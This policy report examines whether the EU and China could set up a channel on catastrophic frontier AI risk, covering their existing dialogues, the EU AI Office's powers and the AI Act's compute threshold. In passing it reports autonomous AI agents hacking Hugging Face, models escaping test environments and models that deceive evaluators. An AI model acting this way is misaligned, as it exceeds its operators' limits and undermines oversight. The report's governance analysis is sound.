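# Prospects for a dedicated EU–China channel on frontier AI risk

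## What would a channel on frontier AI risk be, and does the EU have one with China?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. American and Chinese companies build the strongest ones, while the European Union mostly regulates what others develop. Because the effects of a failure or an attack can cross borders, governments have begun to ask how they would warn one another. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a line for that purpose. As of December 2026, the EU and China have no equivalent. They hold regular talks on trade, finance, foreign policy and digital regulation, but research for this report found no standing arrangement between them for catastrophic risk from frontier models.

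In this report, a channel is a standing arrangement between governments with named contacts, a mandate and a way to meet or send messages. A conference or a summit statement does not qualify.

### The risks it would cover

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes mass harm, for example through weapons misuse, large cyberattacks or loss of human control. At the AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023, China, several EU member states and the European Commission joined the Bletchley Declaration, acknowledging the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, starts from that wording in her essay for di Carlo (2025), *EU–China relations at a crossroads, Vol. IV*, a volume of papers by European and Chinese think tanks.

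Three cases show the kinds of event at issue, though none came near mass harm.

Misuse is the deliberate use of a model to do damage. Arcesati cites Western security researchers who found that hackers based in China had systematically tried to exploit American models, such as Google's Gemini, to make their attacks faster and more efficient. This example is awkward for EU–China talks because several member states have attributed cyberattacks to the Chinese government. Arcesati doubts that the two sides could do much more on this subject than share their concerns.

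An AI model can malfunction without any bad intent by its developer. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, testers found that it handled sensitive internal data insecurely and was easy to manipulate. R1 also fell below the size threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models.

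In a loss of control, a system acts outside the limits its operators set and they fail to stop it in time. In July 2026 about 700 autonomous OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. An open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain the incident, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* by Xiao Qian (2026), deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University.

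Chinese officials now use similar vocabulary. Premier Li Qiang warned in June 2026 of "technological runaway", as Xinhua's *(Summer Davos) China to continue to participate in global governance on AI* (2026) translates it. A Chinese standards committee's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 goes further, listing models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. The framework is non-binding guidance, as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*.

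EU and Chinese delegations could agree to discuss "systemic risk" and still prepare for different topics, because they may understand the term differently. Xiao borrows a scheme from the International AI Safety Report that separates "systemic risks" from misuse and malfunction, and her examples are jobs, education and the protection of children. An EU official who hears the term will think of the AI Act and dangerous models.

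### Four kinds of channel

In a political dialogue, ministers or senior officials meet regularly, set priorities and give their staff instructions. The EU and China created one for trade in June 2026. Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič and Commerce Minister Wang Wentao agreed on four workstreams, told officials to advance them and set up a joint mechanism to exchange data and track trade flows, as Bicer (2026) reported in *EU, China launch trade talks to ease tensions*. A political dialogue on AI could likewise put the subject on the agenda and give officials political backing to discuss it. It would be poorly suited to comparing test results and of little use in an emergency between meetings.

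Talks between regulators are narrower. The EU relies on conformity assessments, while China makes companies file algorithms and models intended for public use. Arcesati thinks regulators could still compare notes on specific issues. Xiao proposes a joint technical working group for the American and Chinese governments on evaluation methods, testing before release, incident reporting and risk classification, and most of that list would suit Europeans too. However, regulators cannot commit their governments on security matters, and they have to be careful about what they share. Arcesati warns in the di Carlo volume that joint work on model testing could give the other side dual-use technology or reveal weaknesses in systems that a rival has deployed.

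Incident notification is an agreed way for one government to warn another of a serious AI failure or misuse. Its main value is in preventing an accident from being mistaken for an attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times article *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A government can use a notification line to give that assurance, but the line cannot make it credible or help a government that does not yet know what its own companies' systems have done. The two governments also need to agree on what to report. In the same article, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff each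 end of the line. Xiao advises starting small, with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies.

Track II talks bring together experts who do not represent their governments; Track 1.5 talks also include officials who attend informally. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, and a series run by Britain's Royal Society and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, have had European and Chinese participants. Experts can try out ideas that officials cannot yet discuss and keep meeting when official relations are bad, but their talks bind nobody. Arcesati, who favours this route, concedes that such exchanges rarely influence policy and notes that the Chinese government strictly controls its experts' contacts with foreign colleagues. On the definition above, Track II can prepare for a channel between governments but cannot replace one.

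### Who speaks for the EU, and who for China

Under the EU treaties, the Commission represents the Union abroad in most fields, including digital regulation and trade. The High Representative, who heads the EU's diplomatic service (the European External Action Service, or EEAS), does so in foreign and security policy, following policy that national ministers set in the Council, usually by unanimity. The Council must also authorise negotiations on any binding international agreement. National security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. Frontier AI risk spans these responsibilities, since the Commission supervises the models, a warning about a hostile cyber operation is a matter of foreign and security policy, and national governments hold much of the intelligence needed to judge such a warning.

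Practice in 2026 followed the same split. Roberto Viola, the Commission's director-general for digital policy, spoke for the Union and its member states at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July (EEAS, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026). A diplomat, EEAS deputy secretary-general Olof Skoog, was expected to lead the December talks with Washington about China (UA.News, *US and EU to resume talks on China*, relaying the South China Morning Post). Some member states dealt with Beijing themselves. After Foreign Minister Wang Yi toured Denmark, Sweden, Finland and non-EU Norway in July, his ministry announced that the four had agreed to strengthen dialogue with China on global AI governance (Xinhua, *China, Nordic countries agree to strengthen dialogue on global AI governance*, 2026). This is China's account, and it may overstate what the four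 countries agreed to.

On the Chinese side the State Council, the cabinet under Premier Li, stands above the ministries, and the Communist Party leadership stands above the State Council. Below them several bodies have a claim:

- The foreign ministry is the most visible abroad, and Wang Yi has led the public case for China's new World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).
- The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, shared the stage with Wang on 17 June 2026. Its deputy head Zhou Haibing told the press conference that China would explore cooperation on AI regulation, as 刘 (2026) reported in *中国政府发布白皮书，推动人工智能全球治理*.
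- The Cyberspace Administration of China runs the filing scheme for public-facing models, and in September 2025 it published the previous version of the safety framework.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy and technical standards, and the Ministry of Science and Technology handles research policy.

Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in February 2025 and present it as the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. It is a network of institutions and has no authority to speak for a ministry.

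No pair across the two lists is a good match. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models, comes closest in function to the Cyberspace Administration, but that agency also polices online speech, which would make it an uncomfortable partner for Brussels. The High Representative and the Chinese foreign minister match in rank, but neither runs a body that tests models. CnAISDA has technical members, but they lack regulatory powers. Washington and Beijing avoided this problem by leaving the September preparations to their senior economic officials, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. This suggests that a leader's confidence in an official can matter more than which ministry the official runs. The EU has less freedom to choose its representatives this way because its treaties set out who represents it on which issues.

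### What exists as of December 2026

Two regular EU–China meetings, the High-level Digital Dialogue on digital policy and the Strategic Dialogue on foreign policy, could in principle take up frontier AI risk, but neither is dedicated to it. The trade consultations of June 2026 have workstreams on trade and investment balance, export controls, intellectual property and reform of the World Trade Organization. AI may come up there as a technology subject to export controls, which is a separate subject from AI safety. The Economic and Financial Dialogue met for the seventeenth time on 23 November. *China holds separate financial dialogues with EU, Russia* (Global Times, 2026) describes an agenda devoted to macroeconomic policy and G20 cooperation.

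In October 2026 the news site Rapporteur reported that Beijing had offered the Commission a seat in WAICO, a Chinese-founded multilateral body that then had 28 members besides China and none from the EU, according to Philenews' *Κίνα προς ΕΕ*. This was the closest China came to approaching Brussels on AI that year. On 23 October the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier denied that any formal invitation had arrived and said the EU already works on AI risk with like-minded partners in the UN, the G7, the G20 and the OECD, according to Interfax's *В ЕК опровергли получение приглашения КНР вступить во Всемирную организацию по ИИ*. The report and the denial could both be true if Beijing had only asked informally whether the EU was interested. In either case, a seat in WAICO would not give the EU a direct bilateral channel to Beijing.

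Less official gatherings have been frequent. The EU's Economic and Social Committee and its Chinese counterpart, both advisory bodies, met in Hangzhou in September 2026. Participants called for closer cooperation on AI governance and argued that no country could handle the risks alone, according to the Chinese state portal's report *China und EU streben nach stärker gesicherter Technologieentwicklung* (2026). Politicians, business people and academics made a similar appeal at the China–Europe Forum in Brussels on 5 November, as 张 and 张 (2026) reported in *第十四届中欧论坛聚焦对话与人工智能合作*. Nobody at either event could accept a warning on behalf of a government.

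As of December 2026, this research has found no public, official EU or Chinese text that proposes a dedicated EU–China channel on frontier AI risk. It may have missed a sentence about Europe in a longer document or an offer made in private. China's official output on AI governance is large and recent, and includes a white paper on international AI cooperation released on 31 October (Science and Technology Daily, *White Paper on China's International Cooperation in AI Application and Governance Released*, 2026). The proposals found come from outside government and are more modest. Arcesati wants political backing for expert exchanges and judged major intergovernmental agreements "out of reach" in December 2025. Jens Eskelund, who has headed the EU Chamber of Commerce in China, argues mainly for common standards and joint industrial innovation in Beijing Review's *Why EU-China Must Team Up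 on AI Governance* (2026).

The EU and China have each gone further with other partners than with each other. In May 2026 the EU and Japan committed to conclude a cooperation arrangement that covers AI safety, according to Prompt Media's *UE și Japonia accelerează cooperarea în domeniul IA, al datelor, al cuanticii* (2026). China has an agreement with the United States on an incident channel. So neither side objects in principle to official talks on the subject, and the lack of a dedicated channel between them needs a more specific explanation.

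### Six tests for a host

Any body that might host a channel can be judged on six points, and recent events illustrate each of them.

- Mandate: the trade ministers named four workstreams in June and told their officials to pursue them, so nobody has to argue about whether export controls belong on the agenda.
- Seniority: a Chinese vice-minister and a Commission director-general chaired the financial dialogue in November, which is high enough to speak for a ministry and probably too low to calm a crisis.
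- Technical knowledge: when hundreds of agents break into a platform, someone on the line must be able to tell an escaped test from a state operation.
- Confidentiality: Rapporteur published the WAICO story, citing diplomats, in the same week that the Commission briefed national experts on the offer.
- Regular meetings: the American and Chinese governments held official AI talks in May 2024 and then, by Xiao's count, went more than two years without another round.
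- Ability to survive quarrels: on 8 September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of copying American models through "malicious campaigns", and twelve days later Bessent announced that the AI dialogue would go ahead.

Some of these requirements conflict. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies, universities and specialist safety groups hold much of the knowledge about frontier risks, while governments hold the power to act in a crisis. Confidentiality is also difficult for the EU, because the Commission needs to keep 27 governments informed and every briefing adds to the number of people who know. Any single existing body may well fail to meet at least one requirement. The work would then have to be shared between a political dialogue that holds the mandate and a small technical group under it.

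## Could the digital dialogue or the strategic dialogue host the talks?

The EU and China have more than 70 consultation and dialogue mechanisms, according to *China and the European Union*, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Many deal with narrow subjects such as fisheries or water. The High-level Digital Dialogue stands out because its members have already discussed AI there, and the Strategic Dialogue because it deals with security. As of December 2026, neither is ready to host talks on frontier AI risk. The Digital Dialogue looks better suited to technical work, provided the work does not depend on the dialogue's rare sessions.

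### The Digital Dialogue and its record on AI

The Chinese foreign ministry traces the Digital Dialogue to a video meeting in September 2020 between President Xi Jinping and the leaders of Germany and the EU. Officials held the first session that month and did not meet again for three years. According to the European Commission, its president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced during a visit to Beijing in April 2023 that the sessions would resume. The ICT Dialogue, a technical forum on information and communication technology dating from 2009, also stopped meeting in 2020.

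The second session of the digital dialogue took place in Beijing on 18 September 2023. Věra Jourová, then the Commission's Vice-President for Values and Transparency, chaired it with Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing. The agenda covered AI, platform and data regulation, research, cross-border flows of industrial data and the safety of products sold online. The Commission's delegation presented the draft AI Act and stressed the ethical use of AI and respect for human rights.

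Jourová spoke of "the extreme risks posed by the exponential growth of AI", as ANSA reported, and concluded that governments would have to design effective global governance multilaterally. She thought dialogue with China was still necessary, even though the two approaches were far apart. She also raised a UN report on the use of AI against human rights in Xinjiang. The EU and China agreed to contribute to the process begun by UN Secretary-General António Guterres, which was to produce a high-level advisory body on AI.

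This is the closest the Digital Dialogue is known to have come to discussing catastrophic risk, and it is not very close. The Commission's official summary of the session doesn't mention extreme risks. In the Chinese account, as relayed in Reuters' *China and EU Hold Talks on AI, Cross-Border Data Flow* (2023), Zhang welcomed foreign companies to share in China's digital economy. The record shows that a European chair could raise the subject in Beijing without wrecking the meeting, but not that the Chinese delegation engaged with it. Jourová also called for a multilateral remedy and did not propose that the dialogue itself take on the work.

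The session did produce a practical agreement on another subject. The Commission and China's customs administration signed an action plan to rapidly exchange information on unsafe products sold online and hold regular workshops on each other's rules. This warning arrangement between regulators is the closest thing to incident notification in the dialogue's record. It was much easier to agree on than an AI version would be, because warnings about dangerous consumer products rarely reveal state secrets.

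There is no public sign of a third session as of December 2026. A July 2026 copy of the Chinese ministry's overview lists only the 2020 and 2023 sessions, but this is weak evidence by itself because parts of the page are out of date. For example, it dates the latest energy dialogue to October 2023, although the EU Delegation to China records another in July 2025. A limited search of announcements and news reports also found no third session, past or planned. If none has taken place, the current gap is already longer than the gap between the first two sessions.

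Jourová has since left the Commission. The most likely European chair is now Henna Virkkunen, Executive Vice-President for Tech Sovereignty, Security and Democracy. She co-chaired the equivalent body with Canada, according to EEAS's *EU–Canada Digital Partnership Council*. Zhang may well still be the Chinese chair. In July 2026 he opened a meeting of Asia-Pacific digital policy ministers in Chengdu, according to APEC's *Ministers Seek Common Ground on AI's Future in the Asia-Pacific* (2026). Both names are inferred from these people's jobs, since neither side appears to have announced a chair.

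Neither side appears to have explained the long interval. A general freeze in relations cannot be the reason, because other dialogues kept meeting. The 2020 video meeting also led to a High-level Environment and Climate Dialogue, which held its sixth round in July 2025. Ministers met on water policy in February 2026, and the financial dialogue met in November 2026.

The digital agenda is a more likely cause. Climate officials have a common project in the UN climate negotiations, while digital officials mostly bring complaints. At the 2023 session, held shortly after von der Leyen had announced an investigation into subsidies for Chinese electric cars, the Commission objected to Chinese rules that stopped European companies from using their own industrial data. By 2026 China had its own complaint about digital rules. Its commerce ministry described the EU's revision of the Cybersecurity Act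 as protectionism under a security pretext, according to Global Times' *China-EU trade talks signal need to manage differences*.

Specialised bodies have also taken over some of the dialogue's work. In August 2024 the EU and China opened separate talks on cross-border data flows, and they held another round in Brussels in July 2025. Once the companies' most urgent complaint had its own forum, there was less reason to bring a vice-premier and a Commission vice-president together. This is a guess, but it fits the dates.

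### The Strategic Dialogue and the war in Ukraine

The Strategic Dialogue dates from 2010. High Representative Kaja Kallas and Foreign Minister Wang Yi, who also sits on the Communist Party's Politburo, held its thirteenth round in Brussels on 2 July 2025. The previous round was in October 2023, according to an older version of the Chinese foreign ministry's overview. No fourteenth round is known as of December 2026.

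The strategic dialogue has a broad scope. EEAS's *China* (2025), the European readout of the July round, covers trade, rare earths, Ukraine, the Middle East, Iran's nuclear programme, Taiwan, human rights and "hybrid threats" (hostile acts short of war), but not AI. The Chinese readout, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the European Union Hold the 13th Round* (2025), does not mention AI either. Most of its text concerns partnership, the history of the relationship and Taiwan.

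Later contacts follow the same pattern. Kallas and Wang spoke by telephone on 2 April 2026, and the Chinese foreign ministry's summary, *Wang Yi Has a Phone Call with High Representative for Foreign Affairs* (2026), covers the Middle East and the state of relations. A week earlier, EU and Chinese officials had held their fifteenth annual consultations on security and defence, co-chaired by a Chinese major general. They discussed non-proliferation, disarmament and the security of space, but the EEAS's *Security and Defence* (2026) does not mention AI.

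Diplomats do not publish everything they discuss, so AI may have come up in private. Wang seems willing to discuss it with Europeans. AI was among the subjects when a European Parliament delegation visited him in Beijing in July 2026, according to Gokce (2026), in *Chinese top diplomat urges EU to refrain from politicizing economic, trade issues*. Still, if either foreign-policy chief had wanted AI to become a regular part of the Strategic Dialogue, they could easily have signalled it with a line in a readout.

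Ukraine takes up much of the agenda, mainly because the European side raises it. At the July 2025 round, Kallas described Chinese companies' support for Russia's war as a serious threat to European security and urged China to end all material support for Russia's military industry. The Chinese readout mentions Ukraine only in its last sentence, along with two other conflicts. At the security consultations of March 2026, the EU put the war first and told the Chinese delegation that China's position continued to affect the relationship. An earlier European readout, EEAS's *China* (2025) of 14 February, covers the war and exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It lists trade, economic affairs and climate change as examples of areas where the EU was ready to cooperate.

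The war in Ukraine takes up the ministers' time and also affects which AI proposals Kallas could make. She goes to these meetings to accuse China of supplying technology to a Russian army that threatens Europe. It would be hard for her to propose at the same meeting that the two sides exchange information about the dangerous capabilities of AI models, which are a dual-use technology. She could more easily propose a contact point for emergencies, because governments need one most when they distrust each other.

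### How the two compare

The table applies the six tests for a host to both dialogues as they stood in December 2026. The marks are judgements based on the public record.

| Test | High-level Digital Dialogue | Strategic Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Partly: AI as a matter of regulation | Partly: security, but no visible work on AI |
| Seniority | Yes | Yes |
| Technical knowledge | Partly: regulators, but few security specialists | No |
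| Confidentiality | Unproven | Unproven |
| Regular meetings | No: two known sessions since 2020 | Partly: 13 known rounds since 2010 |
| Ability to survive quarrels | Unproven | Yes, but quarrels fill the agenda |

The Digital Dialogue does not meet regularly enough to host the talks. A group of experts that reported only to its sessions might have waited more than three years for instructions. It is harder to judge whether the dialogue can survive disputes. The 2023 session went ahead despite the new dispute over electric cars, which is a good sign, but it is not known whether later disputes prevented a third session. The dialogue's mandate would cover only part of the talks, because the Commission's delegation came to discuss rules for companies. Talks about an intrusion by a hostile state, or a model that helps someone build a weapon, would enter areas where the Commission alone cannot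 speak for the member states.

The Strategic Dialogue fails on technical knowledge. Neither the EEAS nor the Chinese foreign ministry tests AI models, and there is no indication in the readouts that specialists from other departments attend. If Wang told Kallas that a Chinese laboratory had lost control of an agent, neither of them could judge how serious this was without consulting someone else. The dialogue gets only a partial mark for regular meetings because its last two known rounds were 21 months apart.

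Confidentiality is unproven for both dialogues. The Commission published its complaints about Chinese data rules on the day of the 2023 digital dialogue, and the EEAS published Kallas's criticisms on the day of the 2025 strategic dialogue. Both sides use these meetings partly to address audiences at home. They could still exchange information confidentially at the same meetings, but there is no public evidence that either dialogue has been used to pass on a sensitive technical warning.

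The best argument for the Digital Dialogue is that its chairs can call on the bodies that handle AI. The Chinese chair, a vice-premier, outranks the several ministries and agencies with a claim to AI policy. Virkkunen's portfolio includes the AI Office, which could supply the European technical partner. The 2023 session also showed that the chairs can pass practical work to officials. But frontier AI risk would compete for attention with the rest of the agenda, including data transfers, cybersecurity law, online platforms and product standards. Most of these affect companies every day, whereas a catastrophic AI accident is still hypothetical. China could also make progress on AI safety conditional on concessions over its technology firms, and the Commission could likewise demand concessions from China. A separate expert group would reduce this problem, though its members would still answer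 to chairs who were arguing about the other issues.

The Strategic Dialogue has a more specific advantage. Its chairs already deal with whether a government meant to do harm, the question that would matter most in an emergency. They discuss non-proliferation, where misuse of AI to make biological or chemical weapons would fit naturally, and the July 2025 round included agreement on the importance of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Kallas and Wang also showed in their April 2026 telephone call that they can talk between formal rounds. According to the Chinese summary, the call took place "upon request", which suggests that Kallas asked for it. However, the dialogue has no one to do the work between calls. The EEAS would have to borrow experts from the Commission and the member states, and would be running a technical dialogue in a forum that the war in Ukraine will dominate for as long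 as it lasts.

An expert group under the Digital Dialogue could compare testing methods and agree on what counts as a serious incident, while the foreign-policy chiefs kept responsibility for messages about hostile intent. Diplomats could sit in the expert group to connect the two channels. Wang Lei, the Chinese foreign ministry's coordinator for cyber and digital affairs, would be a suitable choice. He spoke for China at the ninth meeting of the China–EU Cyber Taskforce in Brussels in March 2025, according to Xinhua's *China offers opportunities for EU's digital development, says diplomat* (2025). The taskforce discusses cyber and digital cooperation and global governance, so it could prepare the talks at working level, but ministers or leaders would need to widen its remit to frontier AI.

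### Getting a mandate from a summit

A summit could solve the problem of authority for either dialogue, because the people who attend can decide which dialogue covers frontier AI risk and instruct officials from several departments to cooperate. The presidents of the European Council and the Commission meet Xi and Premier Li Qiang there, and Kallas also took part in the most recent one, as EEAS's *25th EU-China summit* (2025) records.

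Before the summit, officials would probably agree on a sentence for a joint statement, or on matching sentences for two separate ones. The text would name the subject, the dialogue the expert group would report to and the date of its first meeting. The chairs of that dialogue would then approve terms of reference and ask each side to name its experts. The group would meet, report to the chairs and receive further instructions from them. Since it would only exchange information, it should not need a binding international agreement, although the Commission would still want the member states' support.

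EU–China relations offer several models, but a mandate from above evidently does not guarantee that a dialogue will start quickly or meet often. Leaders meeting by video in September 2020 decided to create the environment and climate dialogue, which held its first round five months later. The two sides set up the water policy dialogue, one of the ministerial dialogues under the summit framework, by a memorandum in 2017, but ministers first met in April 2019 and had held only three rounds by February 2026.

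The most useful model is the dialogue on the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, the EU's disputed charge on carbon-intensive imports. The two chairs of the environment and climate dialogue agreed to create this separate dialogue in July 2023, without needing a summit. That November the Commission's director-general for taxation and customs met a Chinese vice-minister of ecology, who brought officials from the state planning agency, the commerce ministry and the tax administration. According to the EU Delegation, European and Chinese experts have exchanged views regularly since then. An AI group would need much the same mix of departments. Secrecy would be a harder problem for it, because it would have to discuss weaknesses in frontier models that are not public, whereas the import charge is set out in public law.

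China has already made the EU an offer that a summit text could build on. In its account of the July 2025 summit, China said it was ready for "policy communication and practical cooperation" with the EU on AI (Beijing Municipal Government, 2025). 张 and 张 reported that Cai Run, the head of the Chinese mission to the EU, made a similar offer at the China–Europe Forum in November 2026. Stefano Grassi, a Commission official at the same event, focused on trade and recommended settling economic disputes through the trade consultations. China's offer is vague, and neither version mentions catastrophic risk. European negotiators would therefore have to narrow it to safety, or the talks could turn to industrial cooperation and the sale of AI products.

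The summit itself is in poor shape. The 25th took place in Beijing on 24 July 2025, more than 19 months after the 24th. Protocol would have placed it in Brussels, but Xi declined to travel there, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (2025). The organisers then cut it from two days to one. The leaders issued a joint statement only on climate change (Los Angeles Times, *Europe and China agree to take action on climate change*), so China's offer on AI did not become a shared commitment.

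An incomplete search found no date for a 26th summit as of December 2026. In May 2026 the EU's ambassador to China, Jorge Toledo, was still referring to the 2025 meeting when he argued that "dialogue alone is not enough", according to The Brussels Times' *EU warns China dialogue is vital but not enough on key divisions*. Even if both sides want another summit, they may first have to settle where to hold it. After the last refusal, EU leaders would find it awkward to go to China again, and Xi would have to decide whether to come to Brussels.

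A plan that depends on a summit could therefore stall for a year or more. Leaders could instead give the instruction in a video meeting, as they did in 2020. The chairs of the Digital Dialogue could also act on their own, as in the carbon talks or as trade ministers did when they set up four working groups in June 2026. In either case, the founding text should fix how often the experts meet and allow them to keep meeting if the parent dialogue stops. The ICT Dialogue stopped in 2020, and officials did not agree to resume it until the political session of 2023. The data-flow talks, by contrast, were held in 2024 and 2025 with no known session of the Digital Dialogue in between.

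## Could the EU AI Office talk to Chinese counterparts directly?

The AI Office has no authority to open a channel with the Chinese state on its own, but with the Commission's approval it could hold technical talks with Chinese officials. It can already talk to Chinese AI companies, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to compel answers from them. A group of experts on frontier AI would need Europeans who know how to test a model, many of whom work in the Office or alongside it.

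### The Office's role abroad

The AI Office is part of DG CONNECT, the Commission's digital department. Article 7 of the *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (European Commission, 2024) has the Office contribute to the Commission's international cooperation on AI, including on regulation and governance. The Office must coordinate this work with the member states and follow EU policy, and the decision's preamble leaves foreign and security policy to the EEAS. The Office can therefore supply experts and draft positions, but someone else has to decide whether the EU should seek talks with China.

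Article 88 of the AI Act likewise gives the Commission the power to supervise general-purpose models, and the Commission entrusts the work to the Office. Any agreement with a foreign authority would also come from the Commission.

One precedent for technical cooperation is the administrative arrangement on AI safety that the Commission's digital department signed with Singapore's digital ministry in November 2024, which covers information exchange and joint testing. A similar document with China would attract far more attention from the member states, and they would probably have the right to block it. In *Council v Commission* (2016), a case about a memorandum with Switzerland, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission needed the Council's approval to sign even a non-binding text. A meeting of experts with no signed document would be easier to arrange.

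*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Virkkunen has called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations. CnAISDA presents itself as such an organisation, so Chinese officials could reasonably ask whether she meant to include it.

### What the Commission can demand from a company

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. According to the Commission's help page for companies, the Office can request information, ask for access to a model to evaluate it, and require the provider to reduce a risk. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of global annual turnover, or have it restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", in which its staff discuss a company's safety practices and suggest improvements. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI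 models, block market access* notes that these powers also cover companies headquartered elsewhere, and that a company can be fined just for refusing to answer a request for information.

The Office has few people to do this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The research group Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* A scientific panel of 60 experts also advises the Commission, Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports. Regular talks with China would take time from people who already have to supervise OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

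The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026, as reported in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen later said the Commission had sent questions about safety to about ten companies with the most advanced models, and questions about copyright and training data to about 20. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* puts the number of companies asked about copyright at more than 30.

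Virkkunen confirmed that Chinese companies were among the recipients, and a report by the German news agency dpa in Rhein-Zeitung, *KI-Angriffe* (2026), describes the requests to them as binding. The Commission has not named the companies, and it is unclear whether they had to answer questions about safety or only about copyright. DeepSeek is a plausible recipient. An internal document showed that the AI Office was closely monitoring the company over government surveillance, military applications and misuse, according to MLex's *China’s DeepSeek faces EU AI Office regulatory scrutiny across range of risks*.

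These contacts do not amount to a channel with China. A company can explain how it tested a model, but it cannot promise that its government will warn Brussels about an accident at another laboratory. Nor can it say whether Chinese intelligence was behind an attack. The Office must also assume that Chinese authorities could obtain whatever it tells a Chinese company, which limits how frankly its staff can discuss the weaknesses of other models.

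### What a Chinese provider has to do

Latham & Watkins' *Deciphering the EU AI Act* explains that the Act covers companies that provide AI in the EU, wherever they are based. A provider can place a model on the market through an online service or as a download, so a laboratory in Hangzhou can come under the Act without an office or a paying customer in Europe.

Article 54 requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the Union before it places a general-purpose model on the market. The representative keeps the technical documentation and cooperates with the AI Office. This gives the Office a named contact for the company.

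All providers must give technical information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses systemic risk, the provider must also test it for weaknesses and misuse, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Arab48 lists most of these duties.

Incident reports come closest to the purpose of a channel. Article 55 requires the provider to report a serious incident to the AI Office without undue delay. Companies that follow the EU's Code of Practice have between two and 15 days to file a first report, depending on the harm, with the shortest deadline for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A link in Euractiv's article indicates that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the Act.

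The duty to report is less clear when an accident involves a model that is not yet on the market. The Act generally exempts research and testing before release, and experts think it does not cover the recent escapes from test environments, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. But a Commission official argues that the Act can apply if a model breaks out and affects the EU market. A Chinese laboratory that lost control of an unreleased model could take the narrower view and report nothing to Brussels. A channel between governments would be most useful in that case.

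Providers of free and open-source models can skip some of the documentation and do not need an authorised representative, but they still have to follow the rules on copyright and the training summary. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, as *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* states for the documentation rules. This matters for China because many of its leading developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

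### Is a Chinese model over the threshold?

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The lower threshold for counting as a general-purpose model at all is 10²³, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A common estimate of training compute is:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that a model learns, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to correct the model. Only the parameters used to process that token count towards this total. Many Chinese models use a "mixture of experts" design, which sends each token through a small part of the network.

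DeepSeek published the necessary figures for V3, the model on which it built R1, in a technical report of December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

DeepSeek V3's training compute is about a third of the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so the Act does not presume that the model poses systemic risk. Calculating with total instead of active parameters would wrongly give about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well over the threshold. With the same number of active parameters, DeepSeek would have needed to train on about 45 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

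The estimate leaves out some computation that the preamble to the Act counts, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data to improve a model before release. This is unlikely to have tripled the total for V3, but it could matter for a model closer to the threshold.

V3 is also two years old. A hypothetical newer model with 60 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, just over the threshold. Neither number would be unusual for a large developer in 2026.

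Under Article 51, the Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the models the threshold is meant to cover. The criteria include test results, the size and quality of the training data and the number of users. The Act presumes a high impact on the market if a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The legal definition of systemic risk, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, also refers to a model's reach and its possible harm to public health and security. An efficient Chinese model could therefore come under the stricter rules without passing the 10²⁵ threshold.

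The effect of designation would depend on when a model was released. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025, such as V3 and R1, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### The Code of Practice and who has signed it

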